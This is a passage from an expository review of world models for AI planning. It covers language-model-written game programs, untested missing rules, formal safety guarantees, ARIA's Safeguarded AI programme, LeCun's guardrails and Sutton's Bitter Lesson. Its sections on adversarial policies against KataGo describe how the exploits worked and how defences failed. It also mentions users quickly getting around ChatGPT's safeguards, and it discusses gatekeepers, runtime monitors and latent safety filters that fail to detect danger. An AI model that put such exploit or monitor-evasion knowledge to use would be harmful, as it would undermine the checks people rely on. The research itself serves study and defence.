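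The method failed on gin rummy, where the program still got between a fifth and a quarter of test transitions wrong after 500 calls. The researchers suspect the cause is the multi-stage scoring, in which a player ends the round, lays out sets of cards, counts the leftovers and checks whether the opponent has fewer. The program counts as beating Gemini only because Gemini forfeited nearly every game. Against a search that used the true rules, the program forfeited 94% of games.

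The only game that Gemini won was Hand of War, another invented card game. When the researchers withheld the hidden cards from the training records, the guessing functions became less accurate in most games. Results against Gemini were less affected, and in Hand of War they improved, perhaps because the language model could write a simpler program.

### Following formal rules without a program

Game Description Language, developed for general game playing competitions, was already a standard way to give a planner the rules of a new game. It expresses a game as facts and logical rules that a program reads when play begins. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) explains how the language works. The fact (location pacman 5 3) places Pac-Man at column 5, row 3. Rules marked "legal" derive the available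 actions, and rules marked "next" derive the facts of the following state. For example, a "next" rule makes a square blank after a player moves a piece away from it. Any fact that no rule derives is false in the next state, so the description must also state what stays the same.

An interpreter can apply these rules exactly. Świechowski and colleagues tested whether a language model could do so in its head, without writing or running a program. They gave four language models formal descriptions of 35 games. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best:

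| Task | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Give the next state after a move | 95.6% |
| List all legal moves | 83.9% |
| Give the state after five given moves | 73.4% |
| Choose five legal moves and give the resulting state | 65.3% |

In chess, the language model's list of legal moves was complete and correct in only 15% of cases. Later models may do better, but even a small error rate matters in a search that computes hundreds of transitions for every move. With a code world model, the language model only writes the program, which then applies the same rules every time.

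The models also corrected rules without being told to. The description of a game called Farmers omitted the rule that a player who buys or grows one kind of goods loses any other kind already held, but the models applied it anyway. If a designer deliberately removed a familiar rule, the model might therefore still follow it. Replacing familiar names made the task harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for five given moves fell from 73.4% to 64.3% when random strings replaced names such as "capture", and to 52.3% when unrelated dictionary words replaced them.

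### Smaller models and smaller programs

In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with about three billion parameters, to write game programs in a single attempt. They trained it on 23 games and tested it on seven others. Its average score rose from 47.3% to 53.2%, while the larger GPT-4o scored 66.7%.

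Most of these points came from basic checks, such as whether the code runs and has the required functions. On tests of whether the program follows the game's rules, the small model improved from 8.5% to 14.4%, and GPT-4o scored 33.8%. Both the trained model and GPT-4o scored zero on the gin rummy rule tests. Serapio and colleagues did not test how well a search would play using the programs. A strong language model wrote the example games behind the rule tests, so some of the expected answers could be wrong.

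Another way to make the task easier is to write less of the world model. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write only a function that checks whether a move is legal. When the function rejects a move, the language model has to propose another. Illegal moves had caused 78% of Flash's losses in an earlier chess competition. With the check, every move was legal in test runs on 145 text-based games. Across 16 two-player games, Flash with the legality check won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2%.

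Lou and colleagues consider a full world model "unnecessarily onerous" for complex games where a fairly simple strategy works. A legality check alone can restrict only the next real move, as MuZero's mask does at the root of its search tree.

### A missing rule that the tests did not catch

The tests in these systems come from sampled games, so they may not cover a situation that matters in skilled play. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) builds an example from the generalized chess that Lehrach and colleagues invented. Players move infantry, cavalry and a general on a 5 × 5 board, and win by capturing the enemy general. Aguilar Martín added a rule that if a game reaches 100 moves with both generals alive, the side with more material wins. In the original game, this would be a draw.

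This rule decided only 2.5% of random games, because random players usually finish before the limit or have equal material when they reach it. Search programs reach the limit more often. In one measurement, they did so in 28% of games, compared with 7% for random play.

To isolate the effect of the missing rule, Aguilar Martín hand-wrote a program that was exact except for that rule. The program agreed with the true game on at least 98% of the positions that the planner visited, but the planner using it scored 40.4% against an opponent with the true rules, counting a draw as half a win. When both players had the true rules, the score was 49.5%, so the missing rule lowered the score by about 9.1 percentage points. The experiment used 4,800 games, and the 95% confidence interval for the reduction was 6.5 to 11.7 points.

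Programs written by a language model had the same problem. In 20 attempts, GPT-5.4 mini worked from prose rules that left out the new rule. Nine of the programs passed every test but scored only 34.5% in play. In all nine cases, no test game had ended under the missing rule. In ten other attempts, some test games had ended under it, and all ten programs failed. With complete prose rules, all 20 programs passed and scored 47.1%, close to the fair result.

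### How many test games are enough?

Aguilar Martín summarises the risk in a formula:

danger = play cost × (1 − r)ᴺ.

Here r is the rarity, the probability that one random game triggers the missing rule, and N is the number of independent test games. A single game fails to trigger the rule with probability 1 − r, so all N games fail to trigger it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. The play cost is the playing strength lost by using the program without the rule.

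With a play cost of 0.091 and a rarity of 0.025, the danger is

N = 20: 0.091 × 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.055

N = 100: 0.091 × 0.975¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007.

These are averages over many possible sets of test games, but any single program that lacks the rule loses the full 0.091. Lehrach and colleagues used five random games to correct their programs, and a rule this rare would be absent from all five 88% of the time. But their language model had the full rules in prose, so it did not have to discover any from the games.

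A random test needs about 180 games to reduce the chance of missing a rule this rare to 1%, and about 4,600 if the rule comes up in one random game in 1,000. Even a very large random test could therefore miss a rule that matters only in a rare emergency.

The formula assumes that a missing rule harms play equally however rarely random games reach it. To check this, Aguilar Martín varied the move limit. Raising it from 30 to 100 moves cut the share of random games that reached it from 44% to 7%, while the share for games played by search programs stayed between 18% and 28%. The missing rule became much harder to find by random testing without clearly becoming less relevant to skilled play. The test covered only one game and one planner, and an opponent who knew about the missing rule might exploit it more.

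Errors in the program can lower the win rate by at most the probability that the search runs a faulty part of the program at least once during a game. Until that happens, the program and the true rules give the same results, so the planner makes the same moves.

A language model may be unable to fix an error even after it is found. In another experiment, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini received the incomplete prose rules and up to 200 initial games, with new games after each correction. All 120 programs still lacked the rule. Aguilar Martín then found that the error messages had not included the correct results. With those added, all 12 new programs still lacked the rule, although nine got almost everything else right. Aguilar Martín concludes that the models were translating rules, not inferring them. This evidence covers one missing rule and one family of models, so a stronger model might infer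 the rule.

Testing on skilled play detects such gaps better. Aguilar Martín designed Beacon, a small game with hidden information, and wrote a program for it that guessed the hidden state wrongly. The program passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games but lost every game it played. Replacing one of those random games with a game played by a planner that had the true rules exposed the error, though designers may have no such planner outside a game.

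### Which abilities designers get back

With a code world model, designers can again forbid an action throughout the search by removing it from the function that lists legal moves. They can also ban an outcome, such as leaving a door open, if the program's state includes the door, and a programmer can add the door if it is missing. Banning an outcome still depends on correct predictions, because a program that wrongly predicts that the door will close will allow the action that leaves it open.

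People can also read the plan, because each node contains a state with named parts, such as the board and the player to move. In the system that Lehrach and colleagues built, they can trace where the values came from, which they can't do with AlphaZero's value network. The plan is still the program's prediction, so it is wrong wherever the program is wrong.

Designers can change a rule or a goal by editing a function, and the next search uses the new version. Nothing needs retraining if the search relies on random playouts, though a value function written as code may need revision. Designers who add networks like AlphaZero's to strengthen the search would have to retrain them.

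Code restores only part of the ability to check the rules. A programmer can test it separately from the planner, as with a hand-written engine, but passing sampled tests does not guarantee that the program is correct. For tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín compared a program with the true rules in all 5,478 reachable positions and found no errors that could affect a search. Larger games have far too many positions for this, so designers need complete rules to start from and tests that include the situations a skilled planner will seek out.

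A mathematical proof can cover every case without checking each one. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), language models write general plans along with proofs that the plans always work, and the proof checker Lean verifies the proofs. But the models receive a formal description of the problem, and a correct proof will omit any real-world rule missing from that description.

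### Beyond board games

Google DeepMind researcher Carter Wendelken, a co-author of both of the company's studies, says in a talk that his group began with games because they are "well controlled" compared with some other environments, and because a reliable world model is hard to learn for complex ones. Snorkel AI published the transcript as *Code World Models and AutoHarness for LLM Agents* (2026). The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes code world models as verifiable and reusable but notes that each environment needs its own. Attempts outside games have had to assume that some of the hard work is already done.

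*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) simulates a team's software project. The planner chooses an action at each of 12 steps, and the final score rises with finished work and falls with bugs and accumulated debt. A planner that looked three steps ahead using a program written by a language model scored 7.5, the same as with the true simulator. A simple rule of thumb scored 5.0, and random actions scored 3.8.

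Planning with a language model's direct predictions scored 0.0, worse than acting at random. That search looked only two steps ahead because the language model took 86 seconds per project, compared with 0.03 seconds for the program. The result is strong evidence for running code over asking a language model to predict each step. It is weaker evidence about real software teams, because the project was a simulation with exact rules for the language model to reproduce.

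Modeling a physical system also requires deciding what to measure and how the measurements relate. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) tests programs that language models wrote from recorded movements, including those of a robot arm with two joints. The recordings gave the joint angles and the fingertip's position as numbers. The fingertip's position follows from the angles, but every earlier method in the comparison produced a program that moved the fingertip as if it were independent of the joints, which made planning worse. The error is visible in the code, so an engineer who knows the geometry could correct it. A robot working from camera images would first have to estimate the angles and position.

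For driving, *CodeWAM* (2026) uses code only for the car's own motion. People specify the controller and a model of the vehicle, and the program calculates how the car would move under each candidate plan, using equations that engineers can inspect and edit. A neural network then predicts from camera images what would happen in the surrounding scene, including how other traffic would respond.

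## Should the model beneath a planner be written or learned?

Proposals for controllable planning systems differ on where the world model should come from. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for a model explicit enough to support proofs of safety. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, expects a learned model to be controllable if designers add fixed safety costs to the search. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argues that learning with more computing power eventually outperforms knowledge people build into a system.

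### Proving safety against an explicit model

Dalrymple and colleagues define a "guaranteed safe" system as one with a quantitative guarantee that depends on three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it fails to. The system itself can be an unreadable neural network, as long as the verifier can establish what its outputs would do.

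The main argument for this approach is that tests can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but engineers with a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

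They grade world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws |
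| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |

MuZero's dynamics function is closest to Level 1. A program written by a language model could reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it.

An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which an explicit model at least makes visible. They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, that would be evidence that sufficiently accurate models are possible.

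That last argument is weaker than it seems, because MuZero plans at a superhuman level with a model that nobody can read. A model can therefore be accurate without people being able to check it. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that there may be such a trade-off between accuracy and checkability for human behaviour. They suggest describing a set of things a person might do, instead of predicting one, and proving that the system is safe for all of them. For example, the set might include every rate of braking that the tyres of the car ahead allow. A narrow set may leave out what the driver actually does, but widening it makes the system more cautious.

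### Attacks on a Go program with exact rules

Go programs are a test of how much an exact world model achieves by itself. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, has AlphaZero's design and uses the exact rules in its search. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs solely to beat it. These attackers played against a frozen copy of KataGo, and their tree search used KataGo's network to predict its replies.

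The first attacker exploited the way Go games end and are scored. A game ends when both players pass, and KataGo's scoring rules give a player no points for an area that still contains enemy stones. The attacker left a few doomed stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo passed without removing them, the attacker passed too, and the attacker won on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's.

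Wang and colleagues stopped this attack with a hand-written rule that barred KataGo from passing unless all its legal moves were inside its own secure territory. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games, and KataGo played about as well as before.

They then trained a new attacker against the protected version of KataGo. The attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. This "cyclic" attack won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 95.7% of games when KataGo made 4,096 search passes per move. Without the passing ban, KataGo lost 97.3% of games with the same amount of search. With more search, KataGo lost less often but still lost most games. The attacker won 82% of 50 games against a million passes per move and 72% of 50 against ten million, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

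Human amateurs could beat the attacker, but it won against KataGo because KataGo misjudged one kind of position. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. Its search tree contained only correct Go positions, but the network evaluated them wrongly. A Go expert on the research team learned the attack from game records and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games.

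AlphaZero's own design has weaknesses of this kind. Wang and colleagues cite a separate attack on a replica of AlphaZero. The attack won 90% of games against the network alone and 65% when the replica used 800 search passes, the number AlphaZero used in training.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developer began adding cyclic positions to its training games in December 2022, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each. The second defence alternated between training KataGo and training its attacker for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

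The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues.

| Defence | Attack | Search passes per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| Extra positions, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| Extra positions, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Extra positions, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic, with a bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
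| Nine rounds | Final attacker from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Newly trained cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Newly trained cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks take more computation and sometimes succeed less often, but none held against every new attacker. Each defended program could beat the attacks it had trained on and still lose to a variation that a human player would handle in the same way. The transformer result suggests that convolutional networks were not the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never have to learn about the positions these attacks create. MuZero also learns board games by self-play, so learning the rules would probably not remove the weakness.

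The "gift" attack shows most clearly how a program can misjudge a position even when its rules are exact. Go forbids a move that would repeat an earlier board position. The attacker created a situation in which KataGo needlessly gave up two stones and then needed to capture one back, but couldn't because the capture would have repeated a position. KataGo made this mistake even though its rules engine enforced the ban correctly and its network received an input marking the forbidden moves.

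KataGo had an exact world model but no verifier, so these results do not refute the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues. A proof that KataGo never loses from a winning position would have to cover a game with about 10¹⁷² possible states. The passing ban was much easier to enforce because it concerned one action and a condition that a short program could check. An exact model therefore makes some guarantees possible, but how hard they are to prove depends on the guarantee.

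### Complete rules and incomplete models

A correct rules engine for Go leaves nothing out, but a written model of a hospital, a road or a power grid describes something that exists apart from the model. People can get the equations wrong, measure the starting conditions badly or omit something that matters. A flawless proof based on such a model can therefore still fail to predict what happens.

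Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even complete knowledge of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone. People have to learn those facts from observations, which may be incomplete.

They give a simple way to include the model's possible errors in a guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that a policy is safe for n steps according to the model. The policy should then be safe in reality with a probability of at least

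(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A car that makes ten decisions per second makes 36,000 in an hour. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for an hour is about 96.5%. If ε is one in ten thousand, it falls to about 3%. The car may be much safer than that, since many model errors would do no harm, but the proof doesn't establish that.

The formula also does not give a way to find ε. Engineers would have to estimate it from data, and conditions may change after they collect the data. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this problem when they discuss road tests: once people are used to self-driving cars, they might drive more aggressively around them. The same change could invalidate a written model of those drivers. An explicit model makes a failed assumption easier to find, but does not show in advance that the assumption will fail.

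A learned model can also fail in situations nobody anticipated, and its assumptions are harder to find than those of a written model. The difference between games and the world is therefore a reason to treat a written model as incomplete, but it does not justify replacing that model with a learned one. A hand-written model of a machine can be more accurate than a learned one when people understand the machine well and have little data about its failures.

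### What has become of ARIA's programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest practical attempt at this approach that its advocates describe. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could be useful in critical settings under mathematical guarantees. A working demonstration was meant to build support for requiring "gatekeepers", systems that would let a powerful AI act only after verifying its proposed actions.

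In November 2025, ARIA dropped its plan to choose a team to develop specialised AI systems for its tools, because general AI models were improving faster than it had expected. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that many of the necessary abilities now seemed likely to arrive without such a team. In the revised programme plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reports that ARIA moved £18 million to the mathematical tools themselves. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

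As of May 2026, the programme's first focus was cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a current funding call for teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs of its most important properties, under clearly stated assumptions about possible attacks. In an earlier American military research programme, software with formal proofs withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

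Software is a good place to start because a programming language, like a game, has defined rules, and a proof can cover everything a program does under them. But the program runs on a physical computer, and an attacker may exploit behaviour that the rules leave out. Ammann hopes to extend the method to power grids, medical devices and transport. For scientific models of subjects such as climate and epidemics, proofs under the plan may have to establish consistency instead of correctness. Such a proof could show that a model's parts do not contradict each other, but not that a real epidemic will follow the model.

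### Guardrails on a learned model

LeCun's alternative doesn't require people to write the world model. In slides from LeCun (2024), he calls for AI systems that are controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning". The system learns to predict the results of actions, and a planner searches for actions that complete a task without violating its safety guardrails. The planner's problem can be written as

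minimise C_task(s_T) + Σₜ₌₁ᵀ C_guard(sₜ), where sₜ = g(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).

Here g is the learned dynamics, C_task measures how far the final predicted state is from completing the task, and C_guard penalizes each dangerous state on the way. Designers define both functions, so in principle they can change either without training a new policy. This is an advantage over a system that learns its behaviour directly and has no separate place for a rule.

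In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) illustrates the idea with a trip from an office in New York to Paris. A high-level planner decides to go to the airport, and a lower-level one works out how to reach the street and take a taxi. Guardrails apply at both levels. AMI Labs, which LeCun co-founded to develop such systems, says its goal is planning "subject to safety guardrails" for uses that include factories, robots and healthcare. It does not explain in its public statement how people would write a guardrail or check that it works.

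The formula can favor a plan that violates the guardrail. If the guardrail adds a penalty of 10 for a spill, but spilling reduces the robot's task penalty by 12, the plan with the lowest total includes the spill. Designers can avoid this by making the guardrail a strict limit, which excludes any plan with a spill. But a strict limit works only if the predicted state contains the information needed to check it.

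LeCun recommends a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which trains a network to predict its own encoding of future observations instead of every pixel. Unlike MuZero's model, a JEPA can learn without rewards, so it may represent a door that has never affected a reward. But a JEPA can also ignore irrelevant and unpredictable details, which LeCun considers an advantage. Training can't account for guardrails written later, so the model may leave out a detail that one of them needs.

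There is a theorem about when such a model recovers the variables that matter. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, study a form of JEPA training that draws the encodings of related observations together while keeping the overall distribution of encodings Gaussian, the shape of a bell curve in every direction. If the world's true variables z are independent and Gaussian and change in a suitably simple way, the best possible encoder is

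h(z) = Qz,

where Q is a rotation or reflection. The network has then recovered every variable, although each number in the latent state may be a mixture of several.

Klindt and colleagues also proved that planning with this encoder gives the same plans as planning with the true variables, provided that the costs don't change under rotation. Suppose a robot's position is (x, y). Its distance from the centre of the room is the same after any rotation, so a cost based on that distance can be used unchanged. But suppose a guardrail forbids x from exceeding 3 because there is a staircase beyond that point. If Q rotates the coordinates by a quarter circle, the first number in the latent state is −y, so the guardrail would limit −y instead of x. Designers could find the direction in the latent state that corresponds to x from examples with known positions, but they would need examples with known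 values for every variable that a guardrail uses.

Recovery was less reliable when the data did not fit the theorem. Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on images of a simulated arm with two joints. With Gaussian samples of the joint angles, the encoder recovered the angles with an R² of up to 0.95. With recordings of a trained policy moving the arm, the result depended on the time between the paired images. When the images were one frame apart, a linear formula predicted the first joint's angle with an R² of 0.71 but the second's with −0.03, no better than guessing the average. At eight frames apart, the values were 0.80 and 0.78. A simple guardrail on the second joint would therefore have been useless at one frame apart, although a nonlinear formula might have recovered more.

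The size of the latent state matters too. With eight true variables and fewer than eight numbers in the latent state, the encoder kept some variables well and lost most of the others. Klindt and colleagues don't say which variables an encoder will keep, so a guardrail could depend on one it lost.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes how a safety filter fails when a safe state and an unsafe one share the same latent state. The filter reads the latent state, so it must either permit both or block both. Kim and colleagues' robot had this problem with the opaque bottle of rice.

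Designers can supply the missing information by labelling examples as safe or unsafe, and the study compares three ways to use those labels. The first is to train a classifier on the finished latent state, which works only if that state already contains the information. The second is to add the labels to the world model's own training, so that the latent state is trained to encode the danger. The third is to train a separate safety encoder and leave the world model unchanged. The second and third give a guardrail the information it needs, but they require examples of the danger and new training whenever the existing networks have not learned to recognise it.

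A guardrail also has to predict the results of actions that are rare in the training data. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) proves, for a simplified class of models, that predictions can be accurate for the usual policy but much worse for other actions if the data contain too little variety in the actions taken in similar situations. Adding that variety improved planning in the paper's experiments. For a dangerous machine, however, varied data may include the actions that the guardrail should prevent.

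Learned planners of this kind are improving quickly. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports a success rate of 89.7% on tasks that involve physical contact, up from 28.6% for earlier JEPAs, and 46.2% on long tasks, up from 10.9%. These results are good evidence that planning with learned latent states can work, but they measure how often the planner completed its task and do not show how often a planner would respect a guardrail.

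### The case for learning from experience

Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) draws on the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers built their own knowledge into programs, which helped at first, but methods that could use more computing power eventually did much better. Sutton identifies search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computing power, and advises researchers to build programs that can discover things instead of building in what people have already discovered.

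In terms of performance, MuZero is strong evidence for learning the model rather than writing it. It matched AlphaZero without exact rules inside its search, and the same method also worked on Atari games.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Sutton applied the argument to future AI in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect AI agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions over long periods, with rewards based on measurements such as a student's exam results or atmospheric carbon dioxide levels. Such an agent could plan with a world model and correct it when its predictions prove wrong, whereas a person has to notice and fix the errors in a written model.

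Silver and Sutton also see safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could adapt to a broken part or a change in its surroundings, and people's complaints could gradually correct a badly chosen reward. They acknowledge that people would have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods, and that systems that reason less like humans may be harder to interpret. MuZero's slow response to a single changed reward suggests that correction through experience can take much longer than editing a rule, and it comes too late if a mistake is irreversible.

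The psychologist Gary Marcus disputed how much AlphaZero and its predecessors had learned from nothing. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he pointed out that people had designed the tree search and chosen a kind of network that suits a board. He concluded that AI needs more built-in structure, and suggested starting with concepts such as objects, places, and cause and effect.

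MuZero later addressed part of Marcus's criticism of AlphaZero by learning its own world model, but people still designed its search and its network. Marcus counts the search as built-in structure, while Sutton could accept it as a general method that benefits from more computing power. Their disagreement about AlphaZero is therefore partly about what counts as knowledge.

Silver and Sutton's own example of learning from experience also depends on exact rules. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for mathematics, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. People wrote the checker's rules, and AlphaProof could not change them. It learned how to find proofs, but the checker, which people can inspect, still determined what counted as a proof.

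*The Bitter Lesson* describes which systems have performed best, but a designer may have other reasons to write part of a system by hand. A hand-written speed limit does not make a car drive better, but it lets an engineer check how fast the car can go. Learning at scale could outperform hand-written rules in every comparison without providing that check.

### Known physics with a learned correction

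Written and learned models can also share the work. A common design starts from equations that people know and trains a network to predict the remaining error:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ) + δ(sₜ, aₜ).

Here f is the written model and δ is the learned correction. The network has less to learn than if it had to predict everything, and engineers can still inspect f.

For example, a car braking with locked wheels on a level road stops in roughly v² / (2μg), where v is its speed, μ measures the grip of its tyres and g is 9.8 m/s². At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and a grip of 0.7, the formula gives about 29 metres. If test drives on dry roads average 31 metres, a network can learn to add the missing 2. On ice, where the grip may be only 0.1, the formula gives about 204 metres if the grip is updated. If it is left at 0.7, the formula and the learned correction together still predict about 31 metres. The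 equation is adequate, but the grip value is wrong for ice, and the network had no data from icy roads to learn the larger correction.

Engineers can limit how far the correction may move a prediction. If the correction can never change the stopping distance by more than 5 metres, a verifier can check every distance from 24 to 34 metres without analysing the network. The proof then covers everything the network could output, but it doesn't cover ice. To include ice, the engineers could require the car to be safe at every grip between 0.1 and 0.7. A car that must always be able to stop within 29 metres could then travel at only about 27 km/h, even on a dry road, unless it could measure the grip reliably.

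A monitor can reduce this drawback by checking the model while the system runs. Ammann's plan includes designs in which a main controller runs the system, a monitor compares observations with the mathematical model, and a backup controller takes over if the observations don't match the model. If gentle braking slows the car less than the model allows, the monitor can switch to the lower speed. The monitor has to detect the ice before an emergency, though, and the backup controller must be safe in conditions the original model did not describe.

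Dalrymple and colleagues also allow one system to combine strict models of the engineered parts with weaker models of the people around them. *CodeWAM* divides driving similarly, with equations for the car's own motion and a neural network for the surrounding traffic. KataGo with its passing ban is also a mixed design, because a written restriction overrides a learned choice.

How much such a design can guarantee depends on whether a rule relies on the written equations, the learned network, or both. A rule that the car must not exceed 30 km/h concerns only its own motion, so engineers can check it against the written equations and the speed sensor. A rule that the car must not hit a pedestrian also depends on where the pedestrian will go. If a network predicts this, the guarantee can be no stronger than the network's prediction, even if the car's equations are exact, unless the engineers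 also require safety for every movement the pedestrian could plausibly make.
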